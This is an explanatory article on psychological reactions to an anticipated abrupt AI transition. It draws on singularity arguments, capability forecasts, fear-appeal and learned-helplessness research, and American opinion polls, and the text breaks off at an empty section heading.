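# Anxiety and powerlessness in the face of an expected AI transition

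## The expected transition and the terms for people's reactions to it

Many people now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change the world abruptly, within years, and some of them expect it to end human control over events, or human life. The expected transition is this change as people anticipate it, whether they think it will be good, bad or fatal. People are already reacting to it. Some lose sleep, some organise, and some decide that nothing will help and carry on as usual. Psychologists, pollsters and historians can study these reactions regardless of whether the transition happens or people have good reasons to expect it.

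### From the intelligence explosion to AI that improves AI

The British mathematician Irving John Good set out the argument behind this expectation in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intellect far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

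A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that people can no longer predict or steer what follows. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The paper quotes a 1950s recollection of the mathematician John von Neumann speaking of a "singularity" in human affairs, though von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge thought the singularity could come through AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

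Part of the essay describes the period before the singularity. Vinge expected critics of machine intelligence to get good press for a while, because the hardware would still be too weak to prove them wrong. Then people would start to notice signs of the change. Science-fiction writers had already met an "opaque wall across the future", since even their most careful extrapolations soon ended in something unknowable, and other creative people would meet it too. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, until the old prediction of technological unemployment came true. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster. This had once taken decades and by then seemed to Vinge to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that this impression might just come from getting old. The idea of the singularity would also become commonplace as the event approached, but the event might still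 surprise everyone, including the researchers. These were guesses, and Vinge had no data on how people would feel, but he reported that he sometimes thought he would be more comfortable a thousand years away from these events than twenty.

Vinge also argued that if a singularity can happen, it will. Even if every government were "in deadly fear of it", the economic and military advantage of each advance would keep the work going, and a ban in one country would only ensure that someone else got there first. He thought people still had some influence because they set the initial conditions, much as a small push can start an avalanche, but he conceded that nobody might know which push was the right one. His account therefore also gave readers a reason to think that being afraid would change very little.

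Forecasters today give dates for a narrower transition, the point at which AI can do the research that produces better AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In November 2026, all of these forecasters thought this would probably happen during 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

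Automating research would not by itself produce Good's explosion. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which a better model does more research work, the extra work adds to the total research effort, and that effort yields a better model. Progress keeps accelerating only if each cycle improves the model enough to make the next cycle faster, even with a fixed supply of computing power. The extra work might not increase the total effort, because experiments need computing power as well as researchers. Davidson now considers an explosion somewhat more likely than before, but still "far from inevitable".

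Whoever is right, the expectation no longer concerns a remote future. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, and more than five hours for the later Claude Opus 4.5, with a wide margin of error. By the same estimates, horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, roughly a sevenfold rise per year. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly and were getting harder to measure. Most of the tasks used to estimate time horizons involve software. The models did worse on work that calls for judgment.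 METR's researchers found none of the new AI evaluations that the models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Earlier in November, METR had also estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

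### Future shock

In 1965, the year of Good's paper, the American journalist Alvin Toffler claimed that the speed of change itself makes people ill. In a *Horizon* magazine article, quoted in Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016), he asked readers to imagine an entire society, including its weakest and most traditional members, suddenly transported into a new world. He called the resulting condition "future shock", after the culture shock of travellers abroad. His 1970 book *Future Shock* defined it as "the dizzying disorientation brought on by the premature arrival of the future". In a *Time* magazine profile that August, excerpted in Gizmodo's *The Disease of the Future (1970)*, Toffler called it a disease and described the neurosis and violence of the day as a mere foretaste.

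Toffler's evidence for so large a claim was slight. He spent five years visiting people and places connected with change, as Kirkus Reviews noted at the time, and talked with hundreds of experts, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Such reporting can produce a good hypothesis, but to test one, a researcher would have to compare people living through fast change with similar people living through slow change. Two of the book's chapters discuss the body and the mind, with sections on life change and illness, information overload and "decision stress". But even if people who have just moved house, changed jobs and divorced do fall ill more often, it would not follow that a fast-moving society makes its members ill, and still less that people suffer from changes that have not yet reached them.

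Critics also doubted that change in the 1960s was so fast. *Future Shock* (1971), a short essay with the same title as Toffler's book, kept in the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, dated the drastic technological changes in daily life to 1890–1920 and found much slower change in the thirty years before 1971. It attributed recent stress to social, political and ideological upheaval rather than to technological change. In *Social Change and Mental Health*, the psychiatrist H. B. M. Murphy traced the belief that upheaval damages minds back to the French physician Esquirol, who thought his own figures showed that the disturbances of 1830–31 had helped to produce madness. In *Future Shock Revisited* (APF Compass, 2015), a futurist judged that people had proved more adaptable than Toffler forecast, but granted that a case could be made either way.

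Toffler asked a lasting question, whether change can come too fast for people to bear, but he was writing about change that had already arrived. Someone who reads that AI may transform everything in 2027 is reacting to a forecast, so the words for that reaction need some care.

### One warning, three reactions

Suppose a schoolteacher reads a warning about AI and finds it convincing. The warning might date from September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The teacher could react in several ways.

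She might become a worried campaigner. She sleeps badly for a week, then writes to her representative, joins a local group and spends her Tuesday evenings on its work, still worried but busy.

A person might also be a calm fatalist. She thinks the machines will take over whatever anyone does, so she may as well plant the garden, and she sleeps well.

Or she might become helpless, reading every new warning late at night, unable to concentrate in class, and doing nothing in response because nothing she could do seems to matter.

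The teacher holds the same belief about the danger in each case. A pollster who asked her only whether AI might end human control would get a yes every time, but wouldn't learn whether she was losing sleep over it or doing anything about it. Belief, distress and action therefore need to be measured separately.

Fear is the response to a definite and present danger, such as the teacher would feel if a car swerved towards her. Anxiety is the response to a possible future danger whose form, timing or likelihood is uncertain, and this is what the article makes her feel. Nearly everyone says "fear of AI" for both, which is harmless as long as nobody concludes that the danger is already present. Researchers also use the term "AI anxiety" for unease or distress about AI, as measured by questionnaires. It is not a recognised psychiatric diagnosis. Optimists can be anxious too. According to *Introduction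 to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019), Beth Singler argues that anxiety is at the root of both the hope and the fear in apocalyptic visions of AI.

The remaining terms concern control. Perceived control is a person's belief that they can influence what happens to them, whether or not it is true. The last clause matters: the campaigner may be wasting her evenings, and the helpless reader may have more influence than she thinks. Psychologists split the belief into smaller parts, because their models of how a threat leads to action depend on which part is missing:

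- Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out a given action. The teacher knows how to write a letter to her representative and where to send it.
- Response efficacy is the belief that an action would reduce the danger if it were taken. She may doubt that any letter has ever slowed down an AI company.
- Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can bring about the result it wants. She may think that a hundred thousand people writing letters could get a law passed.

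The helpless reader can have plenty of self-efficacy and write excellent letters. But she has no confidence that a letter would make a difference, so advice on writing a better one would not address her problem. Even if the campaigner agrees that a single letter is useless, she keeps going because she believes the group can make a difference.

Powerlessness is the feeling that nothing one does will affect an outcome one cares about. Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. People often have both, but they can have one without the other. The helpless reader feels powerless but is not a fatalist if she is sure that a dozen executives and heads of government could stop the transition tomorrow. Fatalists can also be optimistic. An enthusiast who thinks that AI will cure every disease no matter what governments do is as much a fatalist as the teacher in her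 garden. A person can also be a fatalist about one question but not another. Vinge thought that the singularity would come regardless, but that people had some say in how it began.

### Waiting for something that has not happened

People waiting for an AI transition cannot yet count their losses or see whether help arrives, as people can after an earthquake. The event is also still ahead of them, whereas an earthquake recedes into the past.

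The wait for an AI transition has no fixed end date. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, and when none appeared, the expectation moved to later dates. Vinge's window runs until 2030. Forecast dates can also move closer. In the November update by Lifland and colleagues, the whole group expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. It is hard to brace for a date that keeps moving, and the teacher never reaches a day when they can decide that the danger has passed.

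People get little or no feedback on how they react to the expected transition. If the campaigner works for five years and nothing terrible happens, she cannot tell whether the campaign helped, whether other people's work did, or whether the danger was never there. The fatalist learns just as little from quiet years. Vinge did say that a levelling-off in the growth of computer hardware would count against a singularity, but he also predicted a period in which the sceptics would look right before events proved them wrong. Someone who expects such a period cannot conclude anything from a calm year.

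There is also no agreed probability. Insurers can estimate flood risk from past floods, but there are no past AI transitions to count. The experts the teacher can read disagree, often over the same few charts. Cotra (2026), discussing METR's findings on Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data from inside the companies and finds that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolations overshoot the length of real tasks 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. The teacher cannot settle the matter by examining the evidence herself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted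 most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. She has to decide whom to trust, and how worried she becomes will depend a good deal on whom she happens to read.

That raises the question of how the fear spreads, including who passes the warnings on and whether people's worry comes from the evidence or from one another. Another question is how the expectation affects the people who hold it, and how many of them resemble the campaigner, the fatalist or the helpless reader. The hardest question is how all this affects a society's response. A frightened public might press its government into useful precautions or bad ones, or it might conclude with Vinge that the transition is coming anyway and leave the decisions to the people building AI.

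## How threat and lack of control lead to anxiety or action: theory and laboratory work

People who believe the same warning about AI may campaign, calmly accept what they think is coming, or feel helpless. Psychologists have several models of why these reactions differ so much, and most of them focus on how bad the threat looks to the person and whether they think anything would help. The models grew out of research on illness, pollution, noise and electric shocks, so applying any of them to an expected AI transition requires an inference, and some of these inferences are much safer than others.

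### Judging the threat and one's own resources

The psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman gave the most general account in *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984). They argued that whether an event is stressful depends on its relation to the person facing it. In primary appraisal, the person judges whether anything she cares about is at stake. She may see harm already done, a threat of future harm, or a challenge she might gain from. In secondary appraisal, she judges what she can do about it and whether she has enough money, skills, friends and time. Despite its name, secondary appraisal is just as important and need not come later. People revise both appraisals as they learn more, and they feel stress when the situation seems to require more than they have.

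Lazarus and Folkman also distinguished two kinds of coping. Problem-focused coping means trying to change the situation, like the campaigner's letters. Emotion-focused coping means trying to change how one feels about it, like the fatalist's gardening if it helps her stay calm. They did not treat emotion-focused coping as a failure, because working on one's feelings is sensible when one really can't change the situation.

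Applied to AI, the account predicts that two people who give the same odds of an abrupt transition can differ widely in distress. A programmer who hopes to start a company with the new tools may see a challenge, while a translator may see the end of her career. The account also predicts that news about remedies will affect distress, as news about danger does. A credible treaty, for example, could calm people even if their views of AI itself had not changed.

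The account is hard to refute, though, when researchers only ask people how they feel. People in distress often say they cannot cope, but that feeling may be part of the distress rather than its cause. To find out which, experimenters have to give some people control and withhold it from others.

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, had already split "can I cope?" into smaller questions. From 1977 on, he distinguished self-efficacy from a belief close to response efficacy. He thought self-efficacy comes mainly from past success, and less strongly from watching similar people succeed, from encouragement, and from reading one's own bodily state. Nobody has steered a society through an AI transition, so the strongest source of self-efficacy is missing. People can only build confidence through smaller successes, such as getting a school board to change its rules on AI.

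In a 1982 paper, Bandura argued that people's reactions depend on how the two beliefs combine. People who doubt both their own ability and the responsiveness of the world become resigned. Those who think others could succeed where they can't tend to blame themselves and grow despondent. Those who are sure of their ability but find the world unresponsive tend to protest and try to change it.

The helpless reader writes excellent letters but expects them to achieve nothing. By Bandura's scheme she should protest, yet she does not. One thing she may lack is collective efficacy, which Bandura treated as a separate belief with its own effects. When no individual can solve a problem, people's willingness to take it on should depend on what they think the group can do.

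### Dealing with the danger or with the fear

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, combined threat and efficacy in the extended parallel process model, which she introduced in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why frightening health messages work on some occasions and backfire on others. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) carries the model over to environmental and technological risks. Witte uses "fear" for reactions to future dangers too, most of which would count as anxiety in the stricter sense. Her model runs as follows:

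1. A person meets a warning and judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to reach her. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, she does nothing.
2. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and goes on to judge efficacy (both response efficacy and self-efficacy). If the warning contains nothing about this, she falls back on experience and on what she already believed.
3. If efficacy outweighs threat in her mind, she deals with the danger. She changes her attitudes, her plans or her behaviour. Witte calls this danger control.
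4. If threat outweighs efficacy, she deals with her fear instead. She avoids the subject, plays it down, or decides that the people warning her are trying to manipulate her. Witte calls this fear control.

The size of the threat therefore determines how strongly people react, and efficacy determines what kind of reaction they have. Witte illustrates the first step with radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. In 1988 American officials advised 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but few people did it because few felt threatened. For the other steps she points to France after the Chernobyl accident. European authorities were reassuring the public that their own reactors were safe, but in a poll near two French nuclear sites, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if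 one happened.

The most interesting prediction is that people with a moderate sense of efficacy would do more about a threat as it grew, up to a critical point where the threat began to outweigh their efficacy. Past that point, they would stop trying to reduce the danger and start managing their fear. A run of worsening AI forecasts could therefore leave the campaigner feeling as helpless as the reader, even if her opinion of the campaign never changed.

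Witte proposed a score to show which side of the critical point someone is on:

*discriminating value = z(efficacy) − z(threat)*

Here *z* is a standard score, the number of standard deviations by which a person lies above or below the average of the group. Standardising makes the two scales comparable. Suppose 200 teachers answer four questions about the threat from AI and four about efficacy, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Their threat totals average 18 and their efficacy totals average 12, both with a standard deviation of 4. The campaigner and the helpless reader might then score like this:

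| | Threat total | *z*(threat) | Efficacy total | *z*(efficacy) | Discriminating value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | 24 | +1.5 | 22 | +2.5 | +1.0 |
| Helpless reader | 24 | +1.5 | 10 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

The campaigner and the helpless reader find AI equally threatening, but the campaigner's positive score predicts dealing with the danger, while the reader's negative score predicts dealing with her fear. Standardising the totals before subtracting them matters because subtracting the raw totals, as Witte does in her worked examples, gives the campaigner 22 − 24 = −2, which wrongly predicts dealing with fear.

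The score has two defects that matter for AI. First, standard scores always average zero, so about half of any group will come out as managing their fear, however frightened the group is as a whole. (Witte's own samples divided 20 to 19 and 78 to 67.) Nobody can therefore use the score to measure how many people in a country have given up. Second, it leaves out the first step of the model. A colleague who barely thinks about AI, with a threat total of 10 and an efficacy total of 8, gets −1 − (−2) = +1, the same score as the campaigner, although by Witte's reasoning he will do nothing.

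Witte tested the score in two studies, of 40 and 146 students, who read a message about preventing AIDS. In both, students with positive scores had more favourable attitudes to condoms. Their intentions to use condoms did not reliably differ, and neither did their reported behaviour six weeks later, though only 59 people remained in that analysis. Witte called the results preliminary, and meta-analyses of fear messages provide a much stronger test of the model than these pilot studies.

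A deeper problem is that Witte's examples are mostly dangers that individuals can avoid, for instance by using a condom or sunscreen, and no such precaution exists against an AI transition. Witte counts angry protest by the neighbours of a nuclear reactor as fear control, along with denial, so a researcher who followed her classification would count the campaigner's protest the same way. In Bandura's scheme, protest is the natural response of capable people whose efforts are ignored. Bandura seems closer to the truth for a danger that only governments and companies can reduce, since protest may be one of the few things an ordinary person can do about the danger itself.

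### Dogs, rats and the stop button

The best-known experiments on what causes a sense of powerlessness used dogs. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. Dogs in the escape group hung in a harness and received 64 electric shocks, about 90 seconds apart, and could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the "yoked" group received shocks of matching length, 226 seconds in total, but pressing their panels had no effect. They typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. The third group received no shocks in the harness.

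A day later, Seligman and Maier put each dog in a box with a barrier across the middle. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock began, which the dog could end or avoid by jumping over the barrier. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials, compared with none of the escape group and only one of the dogs without earlier shocks. Since the escape and yoked dogs had received the same amount of shock, the difference must have come from control. Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference, and still acted on this in the box, where it was no longer true. They called the result learned helplessness.

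In a further experiment, dogs that learned to jump the barrier before receiving inescapable shocks in the harness jumped normally afterwards. They also pressed the useless panels more than dogs without that experience. Their earlier success had protected them, while inescapable shocks in the box gave no such protection.

Researchers soon found a similar effect in people. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found in four experiments that it carried over from one kind of task to another, so that people who had sat through inescapable noise later failed to solve anagrams. Hiroto (1974) found more helplessness in people who generally attributed events to outside forces, and in those led to think that the task depended on chance rather than skill. Many people learn about AI from forecasts that present the outcome as beyond their control, which may affect them in a similar way to being told that a task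 depends on chance. This is only an analogy, but researchers could test it by presenting the same forecast with and without a description of the decisions that would change the outcome.

In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation, arguing that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock and that what animals learn is that they have control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the evidence, most of it from rats. Prolonged shock strongly activates brainstem cells that release serotonin, which makes an animal passive and fearful without it having to learn that its actions are futile. If the animal can end the shocks, circuits in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detect the control and reduce the brainstem's response. When researchers switched off this part of the cortex, rats still learned to turn a wheel that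 stopped the shock, but they ended up as impaired as rats without control. When researchers activated it during inescapable shocks, the rats were not impaired.

Under the 1967 explanation, the helpless reader should have a history of letters that came to nothing, but under the newer one, she may never have tried at all. Long exposure to something bad, with no sign of control, would be enough to make her helpless. Experience of control, even in another part of life, might also protect her in advance. Rats that learned in adolescence to stop shocks were still protected eight weeks later, and control over shocks also protected rats against later defeat by another rat.

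But these results have limits. The passivity usually wears off within two or three days. In female rats, control over the shock gave no protection, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel as a habit, without tracking its effect. When researchers blocked a dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, the females shifted to learning that tracked the effect, and control then protected them. Baratta and colleagues call applying these circuit findings to human therapy speculative.

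David Glass and Jerome Singer's experiments with people, collected in *Urban Stress* (1972), are closer to the case of AI. They played participants loud, unpredictable bursts of noise. Some participants had a button that would stop it, but the experimenters said they would rather nobody pressed it. Most people left it alone, so both groups heard much the same noise. Afterwards, those with the button kept trying longer at insoluble puzzles and did better at proofreading, because they had believed they could stop the noise.

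Unlike the dogs, which had real control and used it, these people had only a belief that they had control. If the effect carries over, a public that thinks someone could halt dangerous AI development may feel better even if nobody ever does. The relief may be just as great if nobody actually could, so it is not evidence that a society has the danger under control.

### Uncertainty and dread

Forecasters disagree about whether and when an AI transition will come, and laboratory experiments can isolate how such uncertainty affects people. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) had 45 people play a guessing game of 320 rounds. In each round, a participant saw one of two rocks and guessed whether a snake was under it. If there was a snake, the participant got a painful shock to the hand, whatever the guess had been.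 The odds for each rock changed every 26 to 38 rounds, so participants had to keep learning them. They regularly rated their stress while the researchers recorded sweating and pupil size.

The researchers used each person's guesses to estimate how likely that person thought a shock was at every moment. Stress followed uncertainty, which in this task equals *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated chance of a shock. Uncertainty is highest when *p* is 50% and falls to zero when the person is sure either way. People were therefore most stressed when they thought the odds were even, and less stressed when they were nearly certain of pain. Recent shocks also raised stress. Huang, Shang and colleagues (2017), in *Dread of uncertain pain*, also found high anxiety after signals that preceded a shock half the time.

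Applied directly to AI, this implies that someone whose expectation of disaster rises from 50% to 90% would become calmer. That is a fair description of the calm fatalist, who has stopped wondering whether disaster will come.

The match is weaker than it looks. De Berker and colleagues separated several kinds of uncertainty, and the kind that best predicted stress was the chance that remains even when one knows the odds, as with a coin toss. Uncertainty about what the odds are, or about whether they are changing, predicted stress less well. Because there are no past AI transitions to count, most of the uncertainty about AI is of these other kinds.

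The stress in this experiment also seems to have been useful. People whose stress tracked uncertainty more closely guessed better (the correlation was 0.37 for their own stress ratings, and 0.62 for pupil size in the 22 people with usable recordings). But they learned the answer within seconds in each round, while the campaigner gets no such feedback.

Waiting for something bad can be unpleasant in itself, even when the outcome is certain. In a brain-imaging experiment that Gregory Berns and colleagues published in 2006, some people dreaded a shock so much that they chose a stronger one now over a weaker one later, although the waits lasted less than half a minute. *Social discounting of pain* points out that researchers use "dread" for both the unpleasant state of waiting and the choice to get the pain over with. People might show one without the other.

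In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, 26 of 33 participants preferred to have the same pain sooner, and they would accept more pain to hasten it. A longer wait made people more eager to get the pain over with, but this effect levelled off. The best explanation was that dread rises steeply as the pain approaches and that people add up the dread they expect over the whole wait. For example, suppose the last day of waiting brings one unit of dread and each earlier day brings half as much as the day after it. A three-day wait then brings 1.75 units and a year's wait just under 2, because nearly all the dread falls in the final days.

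If people dread an AI transition in this way, moving its expected date from twenty years away to fifteen should hardly trouble them, while moving it from two years to one should trouble them a great deal. A date that keeps slipping would keep them in the period when dread changes fastest. But the study tested long delays only with imaginary dental appointments. The wish to get it over with may also not carry over at all, because a person takes the shock early in order to enjoy the time after it. Someone who expects the transition to kill everyone gains nothing by hurrying it, though someone who expects only to lose her job might prefer to lose it this spring and start retraining.

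### Borrowing control from God, government or patterns

People who lack control may give up or manage their feelings. According to compensatory control theory, they may also look for control elsewhere. Believing that someone or something else is ordering their lives should comfort them. Aaron Kay and colleagues made the case for this in *God and the Government* (2008). In their experiments, lowering people's sense of control made them believe more strongly in a God who controls events and defend their social and political system more. Across 67 nations, people with less sense of personal control also supported government control more. Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky reported six experiments in *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (2008), in which people who lacked control saw images in random noise, false correlations in stock-market information, and conspiracies.

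What these experiments can tell us about AI depends on whether others got the same results when they repeated them. If the findings hold, people who feel frightened and powerless about AI might rally to their governments, turn to religion, or come to believe that a hidden group had planned the whole thing.

In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018) repeated the central experiment on God with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States; the original had nine people per group. Kay was a co-author. As in the original, participants wrote about a recent pleasant event that they had controlled either completely or not at all, then rated their belief in a controlling God on a seven-point scale. In the Netherlands, people reminded of lacking control averaged 2.55 and the others 2.76, the opposite of the predicted difference. In the United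 States, people reminded of lacking control averaged 3.37 and the others 3.20. The Dutch data were about 5 times as likely if the reminder had no effect as if it had one, and the American data about 11 times as likely.

The reminder also failed to lower participants' general sense of control, so they had no loss of control to compensate for, and the replication does not refute the theory. It does cast doubt on the many other studies that rely on the same brief reminiscence task. American participants who felt less in control of their lives did believe more in a controlling God. But this correlation was absent among the Dutch participants, and it can't show which belief came first.

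Later studies have not supported the claims about patterns either. In *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018), Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder ran seven experiments and found no effect on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs or belief in the paranormal. They also reanalysed an earlier meta-analysis and found strong signs that journals had published the successes and left out the failures. In *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (2020), Stojanov and Halberstadt pooled published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of −0.05 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

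Results outside the laboratory are a little different. In *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*, Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2022) followed people through events that took control away from them. The losing side in a referendum came to believe more in conspiracies, and tornado victims came to believe more in conspiracies about the weather. Changes in perceived control predicted changes in these weather beliefs. Losing control in real life may affect beliefs in a way that a writing exercise can't. But tornado victims are also frightened, angry and out of pocket, and they weren't randomly assigned to be hit, so the loss of control may not be what changed their beliefs.

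Even if people who lack control do look to others for it, it is unclear whom they would turn to. In an experiment reported in *Political change as group-based control*, people in a low-control condition supported the main traditional opposition party less than people in a high-control condition did, though not reliably less than a neutral group. This runs against the idea that people who lack control cling to the existing order. *To change, but not to preserve!* describes a rival theory, that people whose personal control is threatened turn to groups that seem able to act and adopt those groups' norms. Under compensatory control theory, the worried teacher would turn to the authorities, while under the rival theory she might turn to the campaign. On present evidence, neither theory can be relied on to predict what people will do about AI.

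### From seconds of shock to years of waiting

Even the solid laboratory results come from situations very unlike the teacher's. The dogs and rats received many shocks, and none of these experiments tested an animal that had only been warned of them. People who expect an AI transition may already have lost work or seen their field change, but the event they fear most has not happened to them. For them, the nearest equivalent of an uncontrollable shock may be the daily news, which they cannot change. But unlike the dogs, which could not leave the harness, the teacher can escape the news by putting the phone down.

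The yoked dogs' shocks added up to less than four minutes, and in earlier work the passivity had gone after 48 hours. But five of the six dogs that became helpless in 1967 still failed on every trial a week later. Unlike the dogs in the earlier work, they had already failed once in the box, and Seligman and Maier suggested that the box itself had come to prolong the effect. A person who tries to influence AI policy, fails, and then encounters the subject every morning might be in a similar position. But over a few years people can either adapt to a constant threat or wear down under it, and an experiment that ends the same afternoon cannot show which will happen.

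The snake experiment offers one hint about longer periods. Participants who reported more life stress over the past month behaved as if the odds were less stable (a correlation of 0.39). Stress may lead people to expect instability, or expecting instability may make life more stressful. Either way, people already differ in how stable they expect the world to be when they hear a warning about AI.

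The comparison between having control and lacking it seems the safest to apply to AI. The experimenters held the shocks or the noise constant and changed only the control, and this made a difference in dogs, male rats and people. It is reasonable to expect that perceived control also affects how people bear the wait for AI. Studies of people who are actually waiting are needed to find out how large the effect is, how long it lasts and whether it ever leads to political action.

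### When powerlessness is accurate

A sense of powerlessness can be accurate, though the laboratory work also leaves the impression that it is a mistake. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a 2025 review, describes helplessness as a perceived lack of control in situations where control might still be possible. That was true of the dogs in the box. But the yoked dogs that stopped pressing the panel in the harness were right, because the panel did nothing. It is worth working out whether the teacher is also right about her lack of control before treating her powerlessness as a symptom.

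Baratta and colleagues' definition of control allows for this. An individual has control over an outcome if its probability differs depending on whether she acts. Suppose a law to slow down dangerous AI work has a 10% chance of passing if nobody writes to the legislature and a 60% chance if 100,000 people do. For simplicity, assume each letter raises the chance by the same amount.

- All the letters together raise the chance by 50 percentage points.
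- One letter raises it by 50 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0005 percentage points, or 1 in 200,000.

The teacher who says "my letter won't make any difference" is right for every practical purpose, because neither she nor a pollster would notice a change of 1 in 200,000. She can also correctly believe that the letter-writers as a group can make the law six times as likely to pass. She can accurately judge her self-efficacy and collective efficacy to be high, and the response efficacy of her own letter to be close to zero. But if all 100,000 people consider only the effect of their own letters, none will write, and the law's chance of passing will stay at 10%.

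Her letter can still be worth the hour it takes. If the law would benefit 60 million people, a 1-in-200,000 chance of getting it passed does as much good, on average, as giving the same benefit to 300 people for certain. If she also persuades fifty others to write who otherwise would not have, her total chance of bringing the law about rises to about 1 in 4,000.

Telling someone in her position that she can make a difference is misleading, and she may well see through it. Accurate information about the group, and evidence that the others will take part, would serve her better. But the numbers could easily be different. If 100,000 letters moved the chance only from 10% to 10.1%, the group would be almost as powerless as she is, and her collective efficacy ought to be low. Finding out which case she is in would require studying legislatures and AI companies rather than the teacher herself.

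## What opinion polls show about fear of AI and the sense of control

Unlike the laboratory work, opinion polls question people who are actually waiting to see what AI brings, in samples that represent a whole country. But pollsters get only a few seconds of each person's attention and offer a handful of prepared answers. Polls can therefore measure how many people think AI is dangerous and whether that number is growing, but they show much less about how people live with that belief.

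### Concern about human survival

In September 2026, a month of prominent warnings from inside the AI industry, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The results, published as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), show that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Headlines combined these two groups into 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

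This question is easy to answer yes to, because it asks about something that "could potentially" happen, and a threat to survival need not end in anyone's death. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the answers to mean that 73% believe there is a risk. That seems fair, but a person can believe in a risk and think it very small. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 76% of American voters already said that AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race.

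Other polls that September had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. News outlets described what seems to have been a single Politico poll in increasingly strong terms. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams' headline used the word "fear" instead, in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Two days later, Landymore (2026) used "terrified" in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

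People can tell pollsters they are "concerned" about something without being distressed by it. Most people who say they are very concerned about the national debt, for example, still sleep well. A question about concern measures whether people think something is bad and deserves attention, not how often they think about it, whether they can stop, or whether it interferes with their work.

Much of this concern is also about things other than an abrupt transition. In a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, 57% of people rated the risks of AI for society as high. The most common reason people gave in their own words was that AI would weaken human skills and connections (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to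 harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

Americans are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In February 2026, 40% told Pew that AI would have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected a negative effect on themselves (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). More people expected a positive effect on themselves (23%) than on society (16%). Someone can therefore be pessimistic about AI without feeling personally threatened by it.

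### Five years of the same questions

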